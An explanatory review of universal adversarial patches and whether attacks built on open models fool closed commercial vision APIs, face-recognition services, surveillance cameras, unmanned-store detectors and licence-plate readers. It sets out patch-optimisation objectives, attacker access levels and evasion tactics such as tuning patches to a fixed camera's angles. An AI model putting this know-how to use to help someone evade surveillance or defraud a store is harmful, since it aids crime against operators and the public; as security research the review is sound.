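# The threat from universal adversarial patches to closed commercial and deployed vision systems

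## What is a universal patch, and what is a closed system?

A universal adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a computer vision model err. It is called "universal" because the same print should work whatever else is in view, and from a range of distances and angles. An attacker computes the pattern once, prints it, and puts it where a camera will capture it, such as on a shirt or a road sign. Most earlier adversarial attacks altered every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice, so the attacker needed control of the image itself. With a patch, the attacker only needs to place it in the scene, and it can be as conspicuous as they like.

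Researchers have mostly built and tested patches on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a network's output. The cameras, cars and drones that people buy are usually closed systems, meaning products or services whose weights, architecture and training data are not public. Patches built on one model tend to work much less well on another, so some people conclude that closed products face little risk. Whether they are right depends partly on how patches are made and partly on what an attacker can obtain.

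### Making a patch

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a sticker that confuses image classifiers, networks that assign a single label to a whole picture. VGG16, an open classifier, labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The procedure is easy to describe. Start from any pattern. Paste it into a photograph at a random place, size and angle, run the classifier, and work out how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would affect the probability of "toaster". (These rates of change are the gradients, and computing them takes the model's weights.) Shift every pixel a little in the helpful direction, then repeat with fresh photographs and fresh placements, many times over. The classifier itself never changes. In symbols, the attacker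 wants

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here *p* is the pattern, a grid of pixel colours. The photograph *x* comes at random from a training set *X*, the transformation *t* (a rotation or a change of scale) from a distribution *T*, and the location *l* from a distribution *L*. The operator *A* applies *t* to the pattern and pastes the result onto *x* at *l*. Pr(*ŷ* | ·) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class *ŷ*, here "toaster", for the resulting picture. 𝔼 is the average over the random draws, and arg max means that *p̂* is the pattern with the highest average.

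The averaging makes the patch universal, because a pattern that worked only on a wooden table, or only when upright, would score badly over the whole range of draws. The technique is called expectation over transformation, and the choice of *T* largely determines what the printed patch can withstand. Brown and colleagues advised readers who printed their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. In *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) rotated their patches by up to 30 degrees during training and also varied size, colour and perspective. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) multiply the brightness by a random factor and add random noise to imitate changing light and imperfect sensors. Because it has to work under such varied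 conditions, a universal patch must cover far more of the picture than an attack on one known image does.

### Why detectors need a different objective

Surveillance cameras and cars mostly run detectors, which return a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Brown and colleagues thought their sticker worked because a classifier gives only one answer per image, so it reports the most salient item. They expected a detector to report the sticker as one more object, a toaster, without changing its other detections. An attacker who wants a detector to miss a person therefore has to optimise the patch for a different objective.

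Many detectors start from a large set of candidate boxes, each with an "objectness" score that estimates whether the box contains anything at all. The software drops candidates below a threshold, often about 0.5, and then removes duplicates. As *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) explains, a patch that pushes the scores of all the relevant boxes below the threshold makes the object disappear from the output. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, therefore minimise the highest objectness score in the image. In the notation above, their objective amounts to

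$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\max_i\, s_i\big(A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big] + \alpha L_{\text{nps}}(p) + \beta L_{\text{tv}}(p)$$

where *s_i* is the objectness score of candidate box *i*. The term *L*_nps grows when the pattern contains colours that a common printer cannot reproduce, and *L*_tv grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, since a camera would blur such detail. The constants α and β set how much these two penalties count. Some newer detectors have no separate objectness score, and for those Bayer and colleagues minimise the highest class score instead.

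An attack on a classifier raises one score. A hiding attack on a detector lowers the scores for a real object, and an appearing attack makes a detector report an object that is not there, such as a stop sign on an empty road. The attack's objective has to fit the task. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches from image classification lowered five open detectors' mean average precision (mAP, a standard accuracy score from 0 to 100) by only about three to four points.

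### From the lens to the decision

A detector is only one part of a product. In a security camera or a car, an image passes through roughly these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Lens and sensor record raw light values | The hardware |
| Image processing | A chip turns raw values into a picture, adjusting colour and noise | Nothing of the method |
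| Detector | A backbone turns the picture into features; a "head" turns features into boxes and scores | Usually nothing, though some products display the boxes |
| Tracker | Software links boxes across frames into one moving object | Usually nothing |
| Decision | A rule raises an alarm, displays a sign to the driver or applies the brakes | The result |

The backbone is the pretrained network that a company can build many different products on. An attacker who knows nothing about the middle three rows is missing more than the detector's weights, because every hidden stage can change a patch's effect.

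The image processors in cameras, for example, are proprietary. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) notes that users do not know how these processors behave and that nobody can compute gradients through them. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) designed patterns to fool a classifier behind one particular camera processor but leave the same classifier unharmed behind others. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against a chosen processor. The patterns were not universal patches, but with patches too, the same network can fail behind one camera and work correctly behind another.

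Trackers differ just as much. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested an adversarial clothing texture against several trackers. The tracking failure rate rose from 8% to 89% for ByteTrack, which builds tracks from a detector's boxes. It rose from 5% to 6% for SiamRPN++, which matches a stored image of the target and does not use a detector.

The system's decision rule also affects whether a patch works. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found a design in commercial cars that they call spatial memorization, in which the car remembers a detected sign until it has passed the sign's position. A patch that hides the sign in most frames may then achieve nothing. It therefore helps to distinguish model-level success, where the patch changes the model's output on single frames, from system-level success,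 where it changes what the whole product displays or does.

### The ladder of access

Researchers usually sort attacks into white-box attacks, which use the target model's weights, and black-box attacks, which don't. That division is too coarse for closed products because black-box attackers can have very different levels of access, and it helps to rank them on that basis.

An attacker with the least access to the target system can rely only on transfer. They compute the patch on a surrogate, a model they hold themselves, and hope it also works on the target. Brown and colleagues tried this in 2017 on Demitasse, another company's image-recognition app. They saw some effect, but only when the patch filled a significant part of the image, and they had not optimised the colours for printing. Choosing surrogates well can improve transfer. Bayer and colleagues tested 280 patches on 28 detectors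 and found that patches made on larger surrogates generally transferred better. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimise one patch against several surrogates at once. Wang and colleagues consider transfer the most realistic threat model for traffic-sign recognition in cars, arguing that the systems are closed and that no effective general method exists for reverse-engineering them.

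An attacker who buys the product has a higher level of access. The weights remain hidden, but the attacker can print a dozen candidate patches, test each one in private, and use the one that works in the attack. The only feedback is whether a sign appears on the dashboard.

Query access gives finer feedback. The attacker submits images to the target and gets answers back, often with confidence scores. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes many real detectors as black boxes that expose scores but not gradients. A search algorithm can use the scores to improve a patch step by step. However, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that such attacks need extensive access, usually cost a lot and easily raise alarms.

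At the highest level of access, the attacker has the target network's weights, through theft or a leak, and can optimise the patch on them directly. The camera's image processing and the decision rule may still be hidden. If the product uses a public backbone, some attackers may have partial access without stealing anything.

### How weak is weak transfer?

The transfer rate is the share of trials in which a patch computed on one model also fools another. Cao and colleagues use a fairly strict version, counting an image as a success only if at least one person in it has no detection box touching them. They computed a patch on YOLO v2, an early member of a popular family of open detectors, and pasted it digitally onto people in photographs from eight datasets. The patch succeeded in 71% of images on YOLO v2 and in 31% to 56% on seven other detectors. Random noise in place of the patch succeeded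 in 16% to 23% of images, so the lower transfer figures overstate the patch's effect. On YOLO v4, the patch scored 13 percentage points above noise, compared with 55 points on YOLO v2.

Older patches do worse against newer detectors. Huang and colleagues rendered six patches published by other groups on clothed human figures. YOLO-v2 detected 31% to 60% of the people, while small versions of YOLO-v8, v10 and v12, which date from 2023 to 2025, detected 92% to 98%. The team's own texture, which covers about 85% of the body, lowered detection to 64% on v8 and 67% on v10, but only to 92% on v12.

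These rates deserve some caution because they vary a good deal with the set-up. Against Faster R-CNN, an open detector of a different design, Huang and colleagues report success rates of 4% to 30% for patterns from YOLO models in one test and 79% for their YOLO-v2 pattern in another, and they do not explain the difference.

Some results also look far stronger than these. Yan and colleagues tested every pairing of eight detectors and report mAP below 45 in all of them, where the same pictures without a patch score 100. But a low mAP doesn't necessarily mean that a person has disappeared. Cao and colleagues show that mAP also falls when a patch breaks one box into several smaller ones, and a car would still brake for those. Covering part of an object lowers the score too. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on a standard photograph collection, three detectors averaged 28 with the adversarial patch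 and 50 with a plain white one. "Weak transfer" therefore means that a patch loses much, but not all, of its effect on most other models, by an amount that varies widely from pair to pair.

### The argument for low risk

The case for thinking that closed products face little risk from universal patches runs as follows.

1. Patches transfer poorly between open models.
2. Closed products differ from open models at least as much as open models differ from one another.
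3. Attackers of closed products have nothing better than transfer.
4. So patches seldom work on closed products.
5. So the risk to closed products is low.

The first three lines are premises and the last two are conclusions. Line 4 can also be tested directly by trying a patch on a real product.

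## Do attacks built on public models fool commercial vision APIs?

Vision APIs (application programming interfaces) are the easiest closed products to test because any customer can upload a picture and get back labels, usually with confidence scores. A researcher can alter a batch of images using an open model, upload each one once, and count the mistakes. If the researcher never uses the answers to improve the images, the test measures only how well the attack transfers from the open model to the API. Published success rates in tests of roughly this kind range from 0% to nearly 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted as a success.

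### What counts as a mistake

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) is a large study of attacks on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. The researchers first had to decide when an API's answer counts as wrong, which is harder than it sounds.

An open classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while an API returns several, and the best one may not come first. AWS labeled a photo of a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). A tester who looks only at the top label would record an error, although all three are reasonable. Mao and colleagues call this the multiple predictions problem. They also describe a label inconsistency problem, in which the API and the surrogate use different vocabularies. A surrogate may have a class called "weapon" where the API returns "gun" or "knife", and slides by Mao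 and colleagues show a service that labeled a microphone in Chinese.

Their solution was partly manual. For each class and service, they read the answers to unaltered photographs and listed every label they would accept as correct. They then ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and AWS, and below 10% for Baidu and Aliyun, which generally give lower scores. An altered image counts as "misclassified" if no acceptable label remains. It counts as "matched" if the response contains the same wrong answer the surrogate gave. An image can be matched without being misclassified, because one response can contain both the right label and the wrong one.

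### The 2022 results

The study covered two tasks, naming objects from ten classes and classifying faces as male or female (which Google did not offer). For each task, the team altered each of 200 photographs in 180 ways by combining different surrogates with nine attack algorithms, producing 36,000 images. The algorithms could change every pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which sometimes left faint visible noise.

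The table gives results for the object task. The averages cover all nine algorithms, with surrogates from the ResNet family of open networks.

| Service | Misclassified, average | Matched, average | Misclassified, random ±0.1 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

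On the face task, the average attack changed the answer for 3% to 12% of faces, depending on the service and the person's gender. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services on these figures, since they used few classes and wrote the lists of acceptable labels by hand. The figures are also out of date. Amazon, for example, has said that Rekognition keeps learning from new data, so the current service differs from the one the team tested.

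The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. One of the simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), did almost the best. It takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the photograph, *y* is its correct label, and *L* is the surrogate's loss, which grows as the surrogate's answer gets worse. The constant *ε* is the largest allowed change, here 0.1. Every pixel value moves by *ε* in whichever direction increases *L*. More elaborate methods, which take many small steps or search for the smallest change that works, fool the surrogate more reliably but transferred less well. FGSM's misclassification rate was about 12 percentage points higher than that of CW2, a well-known method that searches for the smallest change. Mao and colleagues infer that attacks which exploit too much detail of the surrogate are less likely to transfer.

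One of the nine algorithms, UAP (universal adversarial perturbation), is universal in the same sense as a patch because it computes a single pattern that the attacker can add to any image. On the object task it performed almost exactly at the average, roughly 23% on Google and 6% on Aliyun, and about 7 points below FGSM. On the face task it was among the weakest.

An attacker who chose a good surrogate model would have beaten these averages. The team also tried four VGG surrogates, of which VGG-16 worked best. Summing their regression coefficients for VGG-16 with FGSM gives estimated misclassification rates of 45% on Google, 42% on Baidu, 30% on Aliyun and 29% on AWS. For the universal perturbation, the estimates are 25%, 22%, 10% and 9%, in the same order.

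The last column of the table gives results for random noise. The team randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1, and drew new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. These patterns used no gradients, yet they did better than the average attack on every service. FGSM with VGG-16 beat them by only 5 to 12 points, and the universal perturbation did worse than they did on all four services, perhaps partly because its changes were smaller overall. Much of the apparent transfer to these APIs was therefore probably ordinary damage to the picture, as with the noise patches in the tests by Cao and colleagues.

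### Why some studies report 90% or more

*Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (Goodman, 2020) reports success rates above 90% on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, a smaller vision company. Heavier distortion does not explain the gap with the 2022 study, because Goodman's images were no more distorted than that study's FGSM images. Goodman's images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels, which means a typical change of less than 0.1 per pixel value on a 0-to-1 scale.

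However, the criterion was looser, because an attack succeeded if the API's top label was anything other than "cat". Microsoft labelled only 58 of the 100 cat pictures correctly before any attack, so up to 42 of the successes against it may have needed no attack. Goodman also trained the last layer of the surrogate on labels from the target API, using two queries per image, so the attack did not rely on transfer alone.

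Other early studies reached similar rates without a surrogate model. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) reports success rates of about 100% on Google, Microsoft and Clarifai and about 50% on Amazon, using plain noise, rotation and conversion to greyscale. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) tested services that screen uploads for violence, pornography and politicians' faces. Simple processing, such as adding noise or changing the brightness, got images past the filters about 100% of the time. This is a serious failure for a content filter, because people can still recognise the banned picture. It is weak evidence about patches, because these methods alter the whole image and a patch changes only part of it.

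Some high success rates are harder to dismiss. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, a 2025 paper on whole-image attacks, reports that its strongest method changed the top label on Alibaba's API in 92.5% of cases. A weaker method succeeded in 11.6% of cases on the same service, and in 31.1% with the paper's improvement added. Both methods used the same open surrogate model, so better algorithms probably account for a good part of the rise since 2022. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports success rates of 86% on Baidu and 80% on Aliyun, counting only images that were classified correctly before the attack. There were only 50 such images, so the true rate on Baidu could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93%.

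*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) scores 60 images on Baidu by whether the top label is wrong and, more strictly, by whether the right label is missing from the top five. The stricter test is closer to what Mao and colleagues measured. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) tries to produce a chosen wrong label, and in one example Google's API labelled an altered picture "American lobster" with a confidence of 0.89. A few illustrated cases show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed.

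A fair test would start from images that the API labels correctly and count an attack as successful only when the API no longer returns any acceptable label. It would also include a control, and the natural one for a patch is a blank or random patch of the same size in the same place.

### From altered files to printed patches

All the attacks so far change an image file, usually across the whole picture. It is uncertain how much of this evidence applies to a printed patch.

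Mao and colleagues found that misclassification correlated closely with the total size of the change (its *L*₂ norm, with a correlation above 0.8) and much less with the largest change to any one pixel. This favours patches, which can change pixels as much as the printer allows. A patch covering a tenth of the picture has the same total size as a ±0.1 change everywhere if its pixel values typically change by about 0.32. Patches should also survive compression better. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, explain that JPEG compression weakens faint perturbations by removing fine detail, whereas most printed patches are smooth and coarse by design.

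However, that correlation comes from changes spread over whole images. A patch leaves most of the picture untouched, so a network may still recognise the object from the rest. Mao and colleagues conclude in their slides that transfer attacks work better with dense changes than with sparse ones. A printed patch also has to survive being photographed, a step that uploading a file avoids.

The percentages therefore do not carry over, but the large differences between services probably do. Universal attacks are probably also less effective than attacks tailored to a single image, since a pattern that must work on every image cannot exploit the weaknesses of any particular one.

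### Face-comparison services

Services that compare faces avoid the labelling problem because they return a single similarity score for two photos. If the score is above a threshold, the photos are treated as showing the same person. An attacker may try to push the score for two photos of one person below the threshold (dodging) or the score for photos of two different people above it (impersonation).

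Digital edits have worked well against commercial vision systems. In *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained four surrogate models on about three million photographs each, then tuned them on extra images of the people involved. They estimated the computing cost at around $10,000. On three online services (ColorReco, Facevisa and Face++), dodging succeeded in 95% to 98% of trials and impersonation in 69% to 85%. On commercial software from SenseTime, a large Chinese face-recognition company, the rates were 89% and 62%. The extra tuning helped impersonation most. Without it, the SenseTime rates were 70% for dodging and 11% for impersonation.

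Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022), in *ReFace*, instead trained a network that produces a new perturbation for any face almost instantly. These perturbations cut the accuracy of Amazon's face identification from 82% to 16.4% and of Microsoft's face verification from 91% to 50.1%. Both studies edited image files and made a separate perturbation for each face, so neither tested a wearable pattern or a universal one.

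### Tests of localised patches

Few researchers have tried localised patches on commercial APIs, and even fewer on current ones. In an early test on objects, Borkar and Chen used a free online tool to add semi-transparent white patches to pictures of weapons (*Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, 2021). The patches evaded Microsoft's API in 52% of cases and Google's in 36%. Borkar and Chen didn't optimise the patches on a surrogate model, and they adjusted the transparency after seeing the API's answers, so the result is little evidence for or against transfer.

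The recent tests concern face recognition. In *SAP-DIFF*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) designed face-mask patterns meant to make one person pass as another, and added them to photographs digitally. Patterns computed on one open model, FaceNet, succeeded in 3.5% of attempts on Face++, 6% on iFLYTEK and none on Aliyun. When the team optimised the patterns on three open models together, the rates rose to 75.5% on Face++ and 19.5% on iFLYTEK, but only 5.5% on Aliyun.

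Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that Face++ may use an architecture similar to those of their surrogate models. If so, the second premise of the argument for low risk is too sweeping, because some closed products may closely resemble public models. An attacker could not easily tell in advance which products do. The team tested universality only on open models, where a pattern made for one face also worked on 73% to 99% of 500 others.

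Physical tests are even rarer. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a wearable patch that transfers from one open model to another. In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues tried to make a commercial service, Face++, and a commercial face-recognition camera fail to recognise an enrolled user. They computed patches on three open models and displayed them on a phone held near the user's mouth. Similarity scores on Face++ ranged from 0.755 for their best patch to 0.804 for the weakest of three earlier methods. They give no score for an uncovered face and no success rate at the service's threshold, so it is unclear whether any patch would have fooled Face++.

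The results were clearer on the camera, where the two versions of the new patch caused a wrong identification in 48% and 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for the earlier methods. A blank screen or a random pattern did not stop the camera from recognising the person. The test had only five volunteers, and each patch was made for one of them, so the patches were not universal. Still, the five methods ranked in almost the same order on the camera as on Face++, which is some evidence that small differences in an API's scores can correspond to large differences in how often a device fails.

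## Do patches work against deployed surveillance cameras?

Most surveillance cameras do a simpler job than the face-recognition camera that Leonenkova and colleagues tested. They detect that a person or a car is in view, then send an alert or log the detection. Of the many papers that present patches as a way to evade such cameras, nearly all attack an open detector rather than a camera. Researchers usually photograph someone holding or wearing the patch, then run a public detector on the photos on their own computer. This leaves out most of what makes a product closed, including the camera's image processing, its alarm threshold and any tracker.

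Researchers can instead take a camera as sold, walk or drive past it with the patch, and see whether it reacts. Only this kind of test gives direct evidence about line 4 of the argument for low risk, that patches seldom work on closed products.

### Open detectors run on footage

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé attacked YOLOv2, an open detector, with full access to its weights. They envisaged an intruder holding the patch in front of the body on a 40-centimetre square of cardboard. For their main result, they pasted the patch digitally onto people in a standard collection of pedestrian photographs and counted how many of those people YOLOv2 still found. Without a patch the figure was 100% by construction, because the team took YOLOv2's own detections as the correct answers. It fell to 87% with a patch of random noise and to 26% with the best adversarial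 patch. The team treated each missed person as an avoided alarm, but the experiment did not include an alarm system.

They also filmed people holding a printed patch and report that it seemed to work "quite well" if held in the right position, but give no counts. They add that their patches transfer poorly to Faster R-CNN, so a camera running a detector of that design might well have spotted the people holding them.

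Thys and colleagues conclude only that security systems with similar detectors might be vulnerable. Van Ranst went further and is quoted in iHLS's *Now You Can Bypass Camera Surveillance* as saying that the work proves patches can bypass camera surveillance systems. The team never tested such a system, so the work doesn't prove this. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, a 2023 survey, also blurs the difference between detectors and surveillance systems by listing attacks on YOLO and R-CNN detectors under "surveillance human detection attacks".

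Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, compared digital and physical attacks much more carefully, though they too ran open detectors on photographs. They scored detectors by average precision (AP), the one-class version of mAP, and began with digital tests. A patch computed on YOLOv2 cut that detector's AP for people from 64 to 11. A plain grey patch cut it to 48, and a crop from a Seurat painting, which looks rather like the adversarial patch, cut it to 43. Covering part of the body with any patch therefore explains roughly a third of the drop. In the digital tests, the YOLOv2 patch also transferred well to one version of Faster R-CNN, lowering its AP from 82 to 22, compared with 50 for the grey patch.

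The team then printed ten designs as posters and took 630 photographs at 15 places. They counted a full success only when the detector drew no box for the person. The adversarial posters beat the controls, which included a white poster, the Seurat and the YOLOv2 pattern held upside down. The upside-down poster did poorly, which suggests that the exact pattern matters, not just its general look.

However, the patches lost some of their effect when printed. To find out why, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls by printing photographs of people and dressing them in small paper patches. The dolls did only slightly better than the posters, even though the printouts were faithful copies of the digital pictures. The team concluded that the camera's post-processing, pixelation and compression caused most of the loss. An attacker cannot inspect these steps in a closed camera.

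Attacks using clothing were harder still. In 360 photographs taken at ten places, sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time. The pattern had transferred well to other detectors in digital tests, but largely stopped doing so on fabric. The size of the drop can't be calculated because the digital tests used AP, while the result for the photographs is a success rate. AP also overstated the clothes' effect because, according to Cao and colleagues, detectors often split the wearer into several boxes.

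More recent work has much the same design. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes an attacker evading a surveillance system, but the attacker knows everything about the detector used to make the patch. In the tests, the patch was shown on a flat screen and tried on other detector models. Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear printed patches, which worked best 1 to 1.5 metres from the camera. They varied the viewing angle by up to 30 degrees from head-on. A camera on a wall or pole usually films people from further away and from above.

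### A reconstructed shop

Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, came closer to a working system. Unmanned stores use cameras to work out what a customer has taken and what to charge. The team tested a reconstruction rather than a real store's system. It had a shelf, an ordinary webcam and detectors that the team had trained to recognise 21 kinds of snack and 10 kinds of fruit. Real stores may also have weight sensors, depth cameras or radio tags, although Na and colleagues report that Amazon replaced its depth cameras and weight sensors with ordinary colour cameras in 2023.

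They tried hiding attacks, appearing attacks (which they call "creating") and altering attacks, which swap a product's label for one the attacker chose, so that the store might charge the wrong price. The table gives success rates against their YOLOv5 detector, with snacks first and fruit second. For the digital attacks, it shows the better of two patches.

| Setting | Hiding | Appearing | Altering |
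|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, digital | 34% / 39% | 0.3% / 0.6% | 0.1% / 0.8% |
| White-box, digital | 91% / 95% | 35% / 48% | 18% / 23% |
| White-box, printed | 69% / 78% | 24% / 45% | 10% / 10% |
| Transfer from Faster R-CNN, digital | 50% / 56% | 1.3% / 0.8% | 0.5% / 1.3% |
| Shadow model, digital | 72% / 65% | 12% / 21% | 6% / 10% |

The printed results are averages over runs of 150 video frames, and the attacked objects were five snacks and five fruits. The hiding result is convincing for a white-box attack. When the team put a random pattern on one snack and one fruit instead, the detector got the snack wrong in only four of 150 frames and the fruit in only two.

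The results of the other two attacks varied widely by product. Some products were almost impossible to fake, while in the digital tests the appearing attack reached 79% for one snack and 100% for one fruit. The same products tended to be easy to fake on both detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. An attacker who doesn't mind which product appears could therefore do much better than the averages.

Digital hiding attacks on Faster R-CNN succeeded 82% of the time for snacks and 92% for fruit, but random noise alone succeeded 66% and 70% of the time. The altering attack on fruit succeeded only about 2% of the time, no better than noise.

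The attacks were much weaker without access to the target's weights. Patches made using Faster R-CNN hid products from YOLOv5 about half the time, only 16 or 17 percentage points more often than noise did. The appearing and altering attacks almost never worked. Even for the three most vulnerable products, their highest success rate was 4.4%.

Na and colleagues then let the attacker query the target repeatedly. The attacker collects the target's outputs for many images, trains a "shadow model" to reproduce them, and computes the patch on that model. With this method, the attacks regained much of the effectiveness they had lost, as the last row of the table shows. For the three most vulnerable products, the appearing attack reached 33% on snacks and 45% on fruit, and the altering attack reached 14% on snacks and 26% on fruit.

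It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from the queries. The shadow model was a larger version of the target's design, YOLOv5, and learned from the same collection of photographs, while the surrogate in the transfer test had a quite different design. Since the target scored 99.6 out of 100 on the snack test pictures, copying its answers was nearly the same as training on the correct labels. A shoplifter would not have the store's photographs or a stream of labelled boxes, and might see only the bill. Both black-box attacks were digital, so nobody knows how well the shadow-model patches would have worked in print.

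### Cameras tested as sold

Tests of closed surveillance cameras are rare, and most are demonstrations, not experiments. Several companies sell "adversarial" clothing, but an expert quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) says "none of these products are tried and tested". There appears to be no published test of the network cameras with built-in person detection that shops and offices buy. This is odd, because the cameras are easy to buy and their alerts are easy to count. Researchers probably prefer open detectors because others can repeat the experiment exactly and compare scores.

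The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* reports the most striking result against a home camera. The reviewer set up a camera from Imou, a popular consumer brand in Europe, to send a phone notification whenever it detected a human, then walked in front of it in ordinary clothes and in each product. None of the four products from the seller Yelo Pomelo triggered an alert, nor did any garment from another seller, AntiAI. Nothing suggests that either seller had designed its patterns for Imou cameras. If the result is sound, the patterns transferred well to a closed product at the system level.

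The review's result may not be sound. The review gives no distances or number of walks per garment, and it mentions no control, such as a shirt with an ordinary busy print. If AntiAI's $8 medical mask was among the items that passed, something other than the pattern was probably responsible, since a mask covers so little of a person. The garments failed against a program that detects human poses, which the reviewer had built with a free Google tool.

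The other tests concern licence-plate readers, which photograph passing cars and store the time and place. According to a transcript on Coconote, the software usually looks for a plate, or for a shape with tail lights or a rear window around it, then passes that part of the picture to a program that reads the characters, and saves the reading if the program's confidence is high enough. An attacker can therefore try to hide the vehicle or the plate, or spoil the reading.

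Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, tried to hide a car from a camera made by Flock Safety, a large maker of plate readers. Swearingen's project, noRecognition, trains a model to paint patterns, tests them against detection software and improves the ones that fail. According to TechSpot, Swearingen has run about 31 million tests and says the model's patterns have defeated all 11 open-source detectors tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock. At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, Swearingen presented a test on a real Flock camera. The YouTube channel Donut Media had helped cover a Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns, and Bitdefender reported that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing.

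Carscoops (2026) published a fuller account the next month, in which the pattern looked less effective. The camera identified the bare Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence, and Swearingen said it saves a photo only when confidence is at least 75%. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. The August reports probably describe the same test.

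This was a narrow system-level success against a closed product. Carscoops does not mention a test with a plain wrap over the same surfaces, so covering the windows may have mattered more than the pattern. The team could also apparently read the camera's confidence score, which a passing driver cannot. Results on the 11 open-source detectors, which Swearingen could test at home millions of times, were a poor predictor of results on the street camera. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) likewise describes "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". Swearingen is keeping the strongest patterns private, so outsiders cannot check them.

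Benn Jordan, a YouTuber, targeted the license plate instead. The Decoder describes patterns that leave a plate legible to people but make systems such as YOLOv8 and OpenALPR misread or miss it. YOLOv8 is an open detector and OpenALPR has an open-source version, so this belongs with the tests on open models. Carscoops says only that Jordan's stickers could be another loophole. Drivers in Florida can now face jail for altering their plates this way. Altering the plate also leaves the rest of the car visible, and the title of Schneier on Security's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026) indicates that a Flock camera does not need the plate to follow a car.

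An appearing attack on a plate reader needs no optimisation. At an earlier Def Con, the designer Kate Rose showed clothes printed with what look like licence plates, one of them spelling out the Fourth Amendment. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* explains that a plate reader will read the garment as it would a car. The reader is working as designed, since the garment carries something that looks like a plate.

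### What a fixed camera gives each side

A security camera, unlike a drone that follows its target, stays in place, and this helps the attacker. Anyone can see how high it hangs and which way it points, so the attacker can narrow the distribution of transformations (*T* in the earlier notation) to the angles and distances this camera will see. The patch then no longer has to work from every viewpoint. Thys and colleagues suggest training on footage of the scene itself, which they presume would work better than a generic set of photographs, though they did not test this. An attacker who can tell whether the camera reacted can also return to rehearse during the months it stays in place.

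The defender gets many frames of each visitor. Suppose a patch hides a person in a share *q* of frames, and that each frame is independent of the others. The chance of staying hidden for *n* frames in a row is then

$$P(\text{never detected}) = q^{\,n}$$

The printed patches of Na and colleagues hid snacks in 69% of frames. If frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden for one second of video at 30 frames per second would be about 1 in 65,000. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the true chance is higher, and it could be much higher for something that keeps still. A walking person's distance and angle to the camera keep changing, which makes the frames closer to independent. An operator who wants few false alarms may require detections in several frames before the system reacts, which makes evasion somewhat easier.

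An appearing attack can succeed even if the patch works in only a minority of frames. At 30 frames per second, a patch that makes the detector report a nonexistent snack in 24% of frames would do so about seven times a second, which is enough unless the software requires more consistent detections.

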